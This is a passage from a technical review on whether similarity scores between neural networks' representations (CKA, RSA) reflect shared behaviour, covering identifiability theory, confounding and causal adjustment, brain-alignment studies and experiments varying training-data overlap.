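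The guarantee is also exact only at a score of 1. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a hard feature took up around 5% of a layer's variance. A model without the feature could in principle score 0.95 against a model that had it and still fail every task that depends on the feature.

### Do models with the same outputs have the same representations?

Reasoning from behaviour back to representations has a firmer basis, at least for the last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give each possible output y a probability of

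P(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ_y′ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's vector for the input x, and g(y) is a learned vector for the output y. GPT-style language models and many image classifiers have this form. In the language models, y is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Suppose models 1 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities everywhere. Take any two outputs, a and b, and divide the probability of a by that of b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

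( g₁(a) − g₁(b) )·f₁(x) = ( g₂(a) − g₂(b) )·f₂(x)

If the hidden layer has M neurons, collect M such pairs of outputs and put the differences for each model into the columns of a matrix, L₁ or L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹ L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

so one model's representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other's. This property is called *linear identifiability*. It leaves open exactly the kind of freedom that G exploits, so models with identical outputs can still have a CKA below 1.

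The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand neurons per layer can easily meet this condition. The digit network with the elephants could not, because it had 1,024 hidden neurons and only ten classes. Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers, the only ones the theorem covers, were much closer to linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were.

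Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, however, and near-equality implies much less about their representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. Disagreements about outputs that both models consider unlikely therefore barely affect it. Suppose one model looks at a photograph and gives cat 0.999, dog 0.0009 and truck 0.0001, and another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence is only 0.0018, but the first model places the picture on the dog side of the cat region and the second on the truck side.

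Their proof builds on this by giving one model output vectors of length ρ that point in different directions, with each input's hidden vector close to the direction of its correct label. A second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different labels. As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the correct label and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, but their clusters of inputs remain arranged differently. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001 throughout.

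Two image classifiers trained on the same ten categories also learned different representations. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one and between automobiles and horses in the other. Their test losses were almost identical (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This shows that models with similar losses can have different representations. It is weaker evidence that models with nearly equal outputs can, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1. The networks also had only two neurons in the compared layer, which leaves little room to place ten clusters.

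A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares *logits*, the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities. If the average logit distance between two models is small enough, their last layers must be close to linear transformations of each other. For the cat photograph the logit distance is 3.1, because the ratio of 9 between dog and truck counts in full however unlikely both are. KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but the squared distance is only guaranteed to be at most the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either model assigns. With τ = 0.0001 the multiplier is about 3.4 million, so the limit for the cat photograph is about 6,000, while the true value is 9.7.

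The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On a small synthetic task, students trained on KL divergence or logit distance all reached 99.9% accuracy, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.58 and 0.999, respectively. On a set of bird images, a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer, but did little better than chance on the KL students, even though they classified the birds well. The comparison is imperfect because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence on both tasks. Still, a student can reproduce a teacher's answers while losing much of what made the teacher's representation useful for other purposes.

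### Experiments on trained networks

These theorems establish what is possible, and experiments can check whether it happens in networks that people train. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*. They disabled groups of neurons and measured how this changed the network's performance and what a linear classifier could decode from the layer. Every similarity score they tried tracked changes in decodable information more closely than changes in performance. On average, CKA and Procrustes similarity did better than scores based on canonical correlation, but their advantage was smaller for performance.

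In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and intervened by adding a term to the training loss that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. The term's strength, λ, was 0 in the baseline networks and 10 in the specialised ones, with 20 random seeds for each.

| Measure | Baseline | Specialised |
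|---|---|---|
| RSA with baseline | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with baseline | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The measure of neuron organisation compares how neurons are arranged according to the inputs they respond to. It fell by nearly half, while RSA and CKA did not change significantly. Because the researchers set λ themselves, the specialisation term caused the reorganisation. RSA and CKA can miss this kind of change because they ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn a layer of specialists into a layer of generalists. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were not designed to detect such differences. In a separate sweep, however, raising λ to 50 did lower RSA to 0.90.

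The experiment provides good evidence that networks with equal scores can differ in internal organisation, but weaker evidence that they can differ in behaviour. The gap on blurred digits was significant (p < 0.05) only when the researchers averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, and not at any one of those levels. On clean digits, the networks differed by 0.3 percentage points.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a link between representational similarity and behaviour in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and computed CKA for the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. If models became alike by representing the world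 accurately, one would expect CKA to be higher on the problems that more models solved.

The pattern varied by subject. It was clear in science and truthfulness, negligible in common sense (a gap of 0.007), and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the results and have not tested it. Layer width may also have inflated the CKA values, because they used ordinary CKA on only about 200 problems at a time. With that few inputs, two unrelated layers of 2,048 evenly varying neurons would score about 0.91. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which width does not inflate, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), so the overall pattern is probably real even if the CKA values mean little.

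Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). However, the two groups may differ in size, and ordinary CKA rises as the number of problems falls. Untrained models with random weights provide firmer evidence. They had a higher average CKA with each other than the trained models did (0.864 against 0.612) and a higher neighbour score (0.592 against 0.435). An untrained model cannot solve any of the problems, so similarity at this level cannot be a sign of shared reasoning.

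Usama and Chang also argue that models agree on how to encode a problem and then diverge as they produce an answer. They divided each model at the layer where a linear classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. But in another analysis in the same paper, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep drop.

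Finally, Usama and Chang asked whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was 66% accurate on other models. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that models share this information without using it. The support for this is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the classifier had found little to remove. A model also may not need to represent whether an answer will be correct in order to produce it.

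### When observation is enough

Internal activity can still predict behaviour. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were balanced. The training examples fitted two rules: check that every parenthesis closes in the right order, or just check that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The string ")(" separates the rules, since it has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested. Without intervening on the models, the researchers could predict how they would behave on new kinds of strings from their attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives each earlier symbol.

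*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* presents this as a challenge to the view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which studies the same kind of task, shows how a component can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. Models with attention heads (units that compute attention patterns) that tracked the nesting of brackets were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Flattening the attention pattern of some of these heads made the model follow the rule less, as one would expect if the head helped to apply it. Flattening others made the model follow the rule more. The presence of those heads was still a reliable sign of the behaviour, perhaps because the same course of training tends to produce both.

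If models that resemble a known model usually share its failures, a similarity score can likewise help a tester decide which models to examine first, whatever the reason for the link. Predictions from the score will probably hold only for models produced in much the same way as those already studied, and they don't guarantee that making two models less similar would make their failures differ.

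## What can a causal graph and statistical adjustment settle?

When models that resemble each other fail together, the resemblance may cause the shared failures, or similar training may cause both the resemblance and the failures. Researchers who study published models usually can't retrain them to find out. They can instead measure the suspected common causes and adjust for them statistically, but the answer depends on which variables they choose and how well they measure them.

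### The graph behind a typical study

The researcher with several hundred pairs of downloaded language models might now ask whether similar representations cause shared errors, meaning questions that both models get wrong in the same way. In a causal graph, the arrow in doubt runs from similarity to shared errors. The graph should also include the test inputs, the training data, the architecture and the models' capability, because each may affect both similarity and shared errors. The developer chooses the training data and architecture, which also affect capability. Capable models, for example, may have more similar representations, and the few questions they still get wrong may be the same badly worded ones.

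| Effect of interest | Hold constant | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity on shared errors | Training data, architecture, capability | Whatever similarity changes on its way to the errors |
| Training data on shared errors, by every route | Architecture, developer | Capability, similarity |
| Training data on similarity, except through capability | Architecture, developer, capability | Shared errors |

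Capability is a confounder for the effect of similarity but a mediator for the total effect of training data, because better data improve capability, which then changes the errors. Adjusting for capability in every analysis will therefore give the wrong total effect of training data. The table omits the test inputs because they cannot explain why one pair scores higher than another if every pair receives the same inputs, though they can still raise all the scores.

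Selection can also create a trend. Suppose half of all models are capable and half have a conventional design, and the two properties are unrelated. Developers publish a model if it is capable or if its design is unusual. Half of the capable published models will then be conventional, but none of the weak ones will be. If conventional models resemble one another, the capable published models will be more alike than the weak ones, much like the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, even though capability has no effect on similarity. Publication is a collider here, and researchers cannot correct for the selection without knowing something about the unpublished models.

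### Adjusting for a noisy measure of capability

Even with the right graph, nobody observes capability itself. Researchers observe benchmark scores, which also depend on the choice of questions and the wording of the prompts. Suppose similarity has no effect on the outcome, and

similarity = C + e₁
outcome = C + e₂
benchmark score = C + e₃

where C is true capability, the e's are independent noise, and all four have variance 1. Each measured variable then has variance 2 and each pair of them has covariance 1, so similarity and outcome correlate at 0.5.

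The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after removing what a third variable, M, predicts linearly. With S for similarity and Y for the outcome, it is

r(S, Y | M) = ( r_SY − r_SM r_YM ) / √( (1 − r_SM²)(1 − r_YM²) )

True capability has a correlation of 1/√2 with both similarity and the outcome. Adjusting for it makes the numerator of the partial correlation 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the right answer. The benchmark score has a correlation of only 0.5 with each, so adjusting for it gives (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33. A researcher could easily report this remaining correlation as an effect of similarity beyond capability. With 100 independent observations it would be highly significant, and collecting more would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

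Averaging k benchmarks with independent noise reduces the partial correlation to 1/(k + 2), which is 0.17 for four benchmarks and 0.08 for ten. But if the benchmarks all reward the same answer format, they share some noise that averaging won't remove. A researcher who knows the benchmark's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true capability, can correct the formula. Here the reliability is 0.5, and dividing the product 0.25 by it brings the numerator to zero. Studies of whether AI judges favour similar models face the same difficulty when they adjust for measured accuracy.

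### Pairs of models are not independent observations

Forty models form 780 pairs, and each model belongs to 39 of them. If one model has an unusual tokenizer, all 39 of its similarity scores may be low. An ordinary significance test would treat those scores as 39 independent observations.

Treating pairs of models as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Suppose the score of models i and j is uᵢ + uⱼ plus noise, where uᵢ is model i's general tendency to resemble other models, and each term has variance 1. With 40 models, the average over all 780 pairs has variance 4/40 + 1/780, or about 0.101. A formula that assumes independent pairs gives 3/780, or about 0.004, which makes the standard error about five times too small. The trend with language-model capability in the retest by Gröger and colleagues likewise comes from only 12 language models, so its 204 pairs are not independent.

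Cui and colleagues considered the same problem for pairs of images. When they regressed one table of image similarities on another, the noise for images i and j could have been correlated with the noise for i and k, since both pairs include image i. They report no sign of this from a Durbin–Watson test, which checks for correlation between neighbouring entries in a list. This is some reassurance about images, but there is little reason to expect the same of models, which come in families with shared code and data.

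Shuffling whole models deals with the problem:

1. Put the similarities in one 40-by-40 table and the shared errors in another, with the models in the same order.
2. Correlate the 780 entries above the diagonal of one table with those of the other.
3. Put the models in a random new order in one table only, moving each model's row and column together, and correlate again.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of orderings, counting the real one, whose correlation is at least as high as the real one.

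All 39 scores of an unusual model move together, so the shuffled tables keep the original dependence between pairs. Statisticians call this procedure a Mantel test. It differs from the calibration by shuffled inputs, which tests whether two particular models are related.

With four models there are only 24 orderings, so p cannot fall below about 0.04, regardless of the number of inputs. The test also assumes that the models are interchangeable. Ten fine-tuned copies of one model are not interchangeable with ten unrelated models, so it is safer to shuffle whole families when a sample includes both. To adjust for capability, a researcher can subtract what it predicts from both tables and shuffle the remainders, but this test is only approximately valid. Shuffling also does not correct for confounding. In the example with the noisy benchmark, it would correctly show that the leftover correlation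 of 0.33 is not due to chance, but it would not show that confounding produced it.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Shared test inputs cannot explain differences between model pairs, but they can explain why a single pair of models scores highly, as with the scrambled image networks. In that case, the units are pairs of images, and pixel similarity is a common cause of matching entries in the two models' similarity matrices.

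Cui and colleagues remove this common cause by regression. Let K be a network's similarity matrix and K₀ the matrix computed in the same way from the raw inputs. They subtract the multiple of K₀ that fits K best:

dK = K − α̂K₀, where α̂ = Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ²

They do the same for the other network and compare the two remainders using CKA, which gives deconfounded CKA, or dCKA. Subtraction can introduce negative eigenvalues, which CKA doesn't allow, so they set these to zero before comparing. For RSA, they subtract distances instead of inner products and correlate the ranks of the remainders.

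In the cat, dog and truck example, the two networks had a CKA of 0.87. Suppose the raw pictures differ along one dimension, such as overall colour, with values of 1 for the cat, 1 for the dog and −2 for the truck. K₀ has 1, 1 and 4 on its diagonal, 1 for cat–dog, and −2 for each animal with the truck. The best-fitting multiple of K₀ is 81/36 = 2.25 for both networks. Subtracting it reduces the sum of products of matching entries from 175 to −7.25, and the full procedure gives a dCKA of 0.19. Nearly all the agreement between the networks came from the separation of the truck from the two animals, which was already present in the pictures.

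Cui and colleagues tested the method by training 50 ResNets on the small images of CIFAR-10 and comparing each with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Early layers should be alike in these pairs, because both networks need to detect edges and textures. They counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of networks with random weights. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, adjustment raised the proportion from 24% (CKA) to 50% (dCKA), and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, none of the trained pairs scored clearly higher with CKA, but all of them did with dCKA. Beyond the fourth block, none did with either score.

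The size of that improvement depends on how the random networks are made. In an earlier version of the paper, Cui and colleagues also made them by shuffling the weights of a trained network, which keeps the weights at realistic sizes. With these networks as the baseline, CKA identified 41% of the trained pairs and dCKA identified 51%. Much of CKA's apparent failure therefore came from comparing trained networks with networks whose weights were unusually large.

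The other main test concerned transfer learning, in which a network trained on one kind of data is trained further on another. Cui and colleagues took XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages but on English most of all, and trained copies further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original the more its language resembled English. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for dCKA. They had measured each copy on sentences in its own language, so similarities among the Russian sentences could raise the Russian copy's CKA score. In a test with four styles of image, using dCKA instead of CKA raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.75. Each result rests on four kinds of data and on the expectation that dCKA should follow their similarity.

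In a test of whether networks with similar representations lose similar amounts of accuracy on corrupted images, subtraction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

Whether the subtraction removes a confounder depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether two networks have learned similar functions, pixel similarity is a confounder, because even untrained layers preserve it. If they want to know how two systems arrange a set of pictures, keeping similar pictures together is part of that arrangement, and subtracting it removes a real similarity. Cui and colleagues make a similar point about some work in neuroscience, where the structure of the inputs may be a feature that should be kept. They also expect CKA and dCKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks come from one domain.

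Adjustment is harder when the inputs and the task lead to the same arrangement. Two networks trained to separate animals from vehicles would separate the truck from the cat and dog whatever the colours of the pictures. Subtracting K₀ removes this learned separation along with the one inherited from the inputs, because the two are identical on these three pictures. No regression can distinguish them without pictures whose grouping by colour differs from their grouping by category.

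The method also assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect on representation similarity. Adding higher powers of K₀ did not improve the fit much, but Cui and colleagues suspect that the assumption may fail in deep layers, where the method helps least. Subtracting the previous layer's matrix instead of the input's improved detection there. But this also discards everything the earlier layers contributed, so the score no longer describes the whole network's behaviour.

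### When the experimenter chooses the stimulus

Brain research has one advantage over comparing downloaded models, which is that the experimenter can randomize what each participant sees or hears. Nothing about the participant can then have caused the stimulus. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which causal conclusions this randomization permits.

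An *encoding model* is a statistical model that predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a feature of brain activity is relevant to it if the feature varies with the condition. A *decoding model* predicts the condition from all the features together, and a feature is relevant to it if removing the feature makes the prediction worse. The condition may be a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response such as a hand movement, which comes after it.

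| Relevant to encoding? | Relevant to decoding? | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

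The rules follow from three small graphs. In a chain, S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus affects X₂ only through X₁. X₂ adds nothing once a decoder has X₁, so decoding alone would miss the stimulus's effect on X₂. In a fork, X₂ ← X₁ → R, the feature X₂ varies with the response R without causing it, so encoding models of responses can identify only possible causes. In a collider, S → X₁ ← X₂, the stimulus has no effect on X₂, but X₂ still helps the decoder. For example, if drowsiness also changes X₁, a decoder that has a measure of drowsiness can subtract its influence from X₁ and read the stimulus more clearly. Weichwald and colleagues call such a feature brain-state context.

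An encoding model with a chosen stimulus is therefore the only one of the four combinations that gives an unambiguous causal answer on its own. Adding a decoding model can show that an effect is indirect, though only relative to the features the researchers recorded. Weichwald and colleagues tried this on electrical recordings from 18 men whom they told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms over the movement and visual areas appeared to respond directly to the instruction, while those in two higher areas, the precuneus and anterior cingulate cortex, appeared to respond only through other areas.

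Every "no" in the table depends on a failure to find a relationship, which may just mean there was too little data. The rules also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, not because two effects happen to cancel. Hidden activity is less of a worry in an artificial network than in a brain because a researcher can record every neuron, but each neuron is an exact function of earlier ones, which can violate faithfulness. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, decoding from both is no more accurate than decoding from one, even when the input affects both directly.

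### Does one stimulus affect two brain areas in the same way?

Representations from language models often predict activity across large parts of the cortex. The rules above imply that properties of the stimulus affect all those areas, but the effects may differ. For example, some cells in the retina fire more when a light appears at the centre of their field of view and others fire less, so the light predicts the activity of both. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for such differences.

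Formally, they compare P(Y₁ | do(S)) with P(Y₂ | do(S)), where S is the stimulus and Y₁ and Y₂ are the activity of two areas. Because the experimenter sets S, P(Y | do(S)) equals the observed P(Y | S) for each area, as long as no artefact affects both the stimulus and the recording. This holds even if one area influences the other.

The test begins with a linear encoding model for each area and continues only if both models predict new data better than chance. It then uses two further measures:

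- *Zone generalization* is the correlation between the activity predicted for area 1 and the activity recorded in area 2. A high value means that the properties captured by the language model affect both areas similarly.
- *Zone residuals* measure what the areas do not share, including responses to properties that the language model misses. For each participant, the researcher removes from area 1 whatever area 2 predicts, then correlates the remainder between participants. People who watch the same film share only the film, so a consistent remainder must come from it.

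| | Small residuals | Large residuals |
|---|---|---|
| High generalization | The stimulus affects both areas mostly alike | Captured properties affect them alike, but missing ones affect them differently |
| Low generalization | Captured properties affect them differently, but missing ones affect them alike | The stimulus affects them mostly differently |

In simulations, neither RSA nor the accuracy of the encoding models could distinguish these four cases. Toneva and colleagues then applied the test to brain recordings of 90 people who watched about an hour of short clips and six people who watched the film *Hidden Figures*. Representations of the speech from ELMo, an older language model, predicted activity in 34 language areas in both datasets. The left and right posterior temporal areas responded mostly alike. The left posterior temporal area and the left angular gyrus responded mostly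 differently, although ELMo predicted both. These relationships held in both datasets, which had different films, scanners and participants.

But the cut-offs between "high" and "low" came from the simulations, and noise can move an area's correlation across them. Suppose two areas respond identically to a film, and the shared response and each area's noise all have variance 1. Regressing one area on the other removes only half of the shared response, because the predictor is noisy, as the benchmark was in the earlier problem. The remainders then correlate at 0.17 between participants instead of zero, which is still well below the cut-off of 0.6. But if the noise variance were 0.1 in the first area and 4 in the second, the first area's remainders would correlate at 0.71, and the two identical responses would look different. Toneva and colleagues note that unequal noise can make the result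 depend on which area comes first.

### Brain alignment after adjustment

Choosing a text sets all its properties at once. A random choice of passage therefore establishes that something in the passage affects the brain, but not whether it is grammar, meaning or the number of words. To explain brain alignment, researchers have to separate these properties statistically.

The best-known dispute concerns a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, did best, and models that predicted the next word better also predicted the brain recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain works by prediction. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the same recordings, and *Spurious alignment between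 large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 45 models.

One problem with the original study was that it randomly divided sentences between fitting the map from model to brain and testing it, so both sets contained sentences from the same passage. Brain signals close together in time are similar for reasons that have little to do with language. To show how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no linguistic content, which gives similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages. On the main dataset, functional MRI scans of people reading short passages, the baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When they held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

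They then asked how much of the model's remaining success simpler features could explain. If R² is the share of variance in held-out brain activity that a set of features predicts, the overlap between a baseline and GPT2-XL is

overlap = 1 − ( R²_both − R²_baseline ) / R²_GPT2-XL

The main dataset contains two experiments. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. An overlap of 100% means that GPT2-XL adds nothing to the baseline.

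| Features in the baseline | Overlap, experiment 1 | Overlap, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + word meanings without context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL predicted only 3% to 4% of the variance, before correcting for noise in the scans. An untrained copy with random weights also predicted some activity, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a sign that the architecture is brain-like. Length and position accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained copy predicted. An untrained network encodes length as a side effect of its activation function, which gives each word's vector a positive average. When researchers add the vectors up, the total therefore grows with the number of words.

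This evidence is strong against the claim about untrained networks but more equivocal about trained ones. Much of the overlap appears only when the baseline includes word meanings, which are part of what a study of language is trying to explain. Position is also ambiguous. In one of the other datasets, activity in many electrodes rises across a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. If position affects the brain through meaning, adjusting for position removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to study. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the brain responds to position itself or to content that changes with it.

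They also retested the link to next-word prediction, holding out whole passages, sentences or stories. Across all models the correlation remained significant, but it disappeared when they excluded the models that give each word a fixed vector regardless of context, so the trend had come from the gap between those models and the rest. Another part of the original ranking depended on how researchers condense a sentence into one vector. When they used only the vector for the last token, 51.1% of comparisons significantly favoured models that read left to right over models that read in both directions. Fewer than 10% did when they averaged or summed the vectors for all tokens.

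A signed review of the 2025 preprint, on the website *Open reviews* (2025), agrees about the random splits but warns against extending the result to the whole field. The datasets have only five to ten participants each, and the texts are short and simple. The reviewer lists studies that found the link with next-word prediction in larger samples, including one with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording. The published version limits its conclusions to the three datasets and reports that only one of 28 studies with other data had used random splits.

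*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* adds evidence on the other side. Across models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, larger ones predicted brain activity better, and the trend held within a single family trained on the same text. Comparing models within that family closes the graph's path through training data and most of its path through architecture. The trend also held after every model's representations were reduced to the same number of dimensions, so width alone does not explain it. But size improves many abilities at once, so the result does not identify next-word prediction as the reason. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with brain activity also persist after a reduction in dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. This counts against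 explanations that would apply to any large network, but word meanings alone could still explain why a model trained on human language fits brain activity.

Researchers can sometimes test a proposed cause by manipulating it instead of adjusting for other possible causes. De Varda and colleagues had found that the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering predicts how long people take on the same problems, and concluded that the problems require similar amounts of processing in models and people. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed the length of the reasoning in one such model, gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which takes people longer. Vankov and colleagues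 suggest a common cause: the training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, so the model may write more on them without needing to. They manipulated only one model and did not vary its training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. But the small effect on accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra tokens help the model as extra time helps people.

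## What makes separately trained models alike?

A researcher who trains two models instead of downloading them can decide what they have in common, which removes the developer as a confounder. Each pair of training runs is then an experiment in which the researcher sets one possible cause of similarity, such as shared data, keeps the other settings fixed, and compares the finished models.

### Training runs as experiments

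Let S(α, r) be the similarity of two models that share a proportion α of their training examples. The letter r stands for everything random about the two runs, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The effect of going from no overlap to half overlap is

effect = E[ S(0.5, r) ] − E[ S(0, r) ]

where E is the average over r. One pair of models at each level cannot separate this effect from luck. If scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation of s, ten pairs at each level give the difference a standard error of s√(2/10), or about 0.45s. An effect much smaller than s would be easy to miss, and testing the same models on more images would not replace the missing training runs.

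To test the effect of shared training data alone, a researcher has to keep the amount of data per model fixed. Suppose each model trains on 20,000 images. For half overlap, both models receive the same 10,000 images, plus 10,000 of their own. If the researcher instead added 10,000 shared images to 20,000 separate ones, each model would also have more data, and the two might become alike because both had become more accurate.

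Models with no training examples in common can still have a lot in common. Two halves of CIFAR-10 contain the same ten categories, photographed in much the same style. Varying α therefore measures the effect of sharing the *same examples*, not of sharing a source. How much this matters should depend on the amount of data. As a simple case, let each "model" be the average of n independent numbers with variance σ², and let the two samples share a proportion α of their numbers. The difference between the averages A and B then has variance

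Var(A − B) = 2(1 − α)σ²/n

With n = 100, going from no overlap to complete overlap reduces the variance of the difference between the two averages by 0.02σ². With n = 1,000,000, it reduces it by only 0.000002σ², because two large samples from one source already have nearly the same average. Networks are far more complicated than averages, and a rare fact may appear in only one of two enormous datasets. But the calculation gives some reason to expect exact overlap to matter less for large models than for small ones, even if a shared source matters for both.

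### Shared data and shared tasks

Li and colleagues at Duke University found that CKA generally rose with α. They also varied how much the models' tasks overlapped, which was harder to arrange.

The first method was to divide a dataset by category. For example, one model might learn to recognise the digits 0 to 5 and the other the digits 4 to 9. The models then share two categories, but they also share the pictures of 4s and 5s. Raising the overlap to four categories adds both shared tasks and shared pictures, so it is impossible to tell from the results which of the two made the models more alike.

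The ColorShapeDigit800K dataset was built to separate the effects of shared data and shared tasks. Each image has a colour, a shape and a digit. Both models train on the same images, and only the labels change, so one model might learn to name the colour and shape while the other names the colour and digit. Because every pair of models shares all its training images, data overlap cannot explain a difference in similarity between pairs with more task overlap and pairs with less. Which task the models share could still matter. Easy features dominate CKA, so a shared colour task might raise the score more than a shared digit task.

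Li and colleagues concluded that combining the two kinds of overlap had the strongest effect. They also reported mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. The values were 0.360, 0.566 and 0.747. It is tempting to read these as a ranking of causes, but they come from different datasets, and mutual information depends on more than the size of an effect. If the score rises by b for each unit of overlap, and everything is roughly normally distributed, then

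I = ½ ln( 1 + b²v/s² )

where v is the variance of the overlap levels that the researchers chose and s² is the variance between random seeds. Suppose b²v equals s² on one dataset, which gives I = 0.35. On a second dataset, overlap has exactly the same effect, but the scores vary half as much between seeds. I is then 0.80. This gap is larger than the one between the lowest and highest reported values, even though the causal effect has not changed at all. To compare the causes, one would need the change in CKA per step of overlap, on the same images and with the same architecture.

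The team (Vu, Li and colleagues) later presented a broader version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, at ICML 2026. It covers classifiers, diffusion models (which generate images) and large language models. Data and task overlap, described as "possible causal factors" in the 2025 abstract, are now described as "factors" that are "positively associated" with similarity in many of the settings. The evidence is clear for models that classify images or text and weaker for models that generate text.

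The weaker trends are a good reason for caution about how far the finding extends, but less of a reason to avoid causal language, because the researchers set the overlap themselves. A weak trend could mean that overlap matters less for text generation, or that CKA had little room to rise. If two models already score 0.95 without sharing any examples, complete overlap can add at most 0.05.

### Does similarity let attacks spread?

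In an adversarial attack on a vision model, an attacker makes small changes to an image, chosen to make the model misclassify it. The attack transfers if a second model, which the attacker did not target, also misclassifies the altered image. Vu and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily between vision models with more similar representations.

The experiment varied the overlap between the models but did not directly control their similarity. Overlap may make representations more similar, which then helps attacks transfer, or it may affect similarity and transfer separately. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about overlap and attack transfer, but only an association between similarity and transfer.

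Statisticians sometimes get around this by using the variable they did set as an *instrument*. If overlap affects transfer only through similarity, and the relations are linear, then

effect of similarity on transfer = (effect of overlap on transfer) / (effect of overlap on similarity)

For instance, if full overlap raised CKA by 0.1 and the share of successful attacks by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect would be 20 points per 0.1 of CKA. But the assumption is hard to believe here, because two models trained on the same images might both learn to rely on a faint texture that happens to appear with one category. An attacker could exploit that texture in both models even if it accounted for too little of the layer's variance to change CKA much. The formula would then count the texture's effect as an effect of similarity.

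### What makes a vision model resemble the brain?

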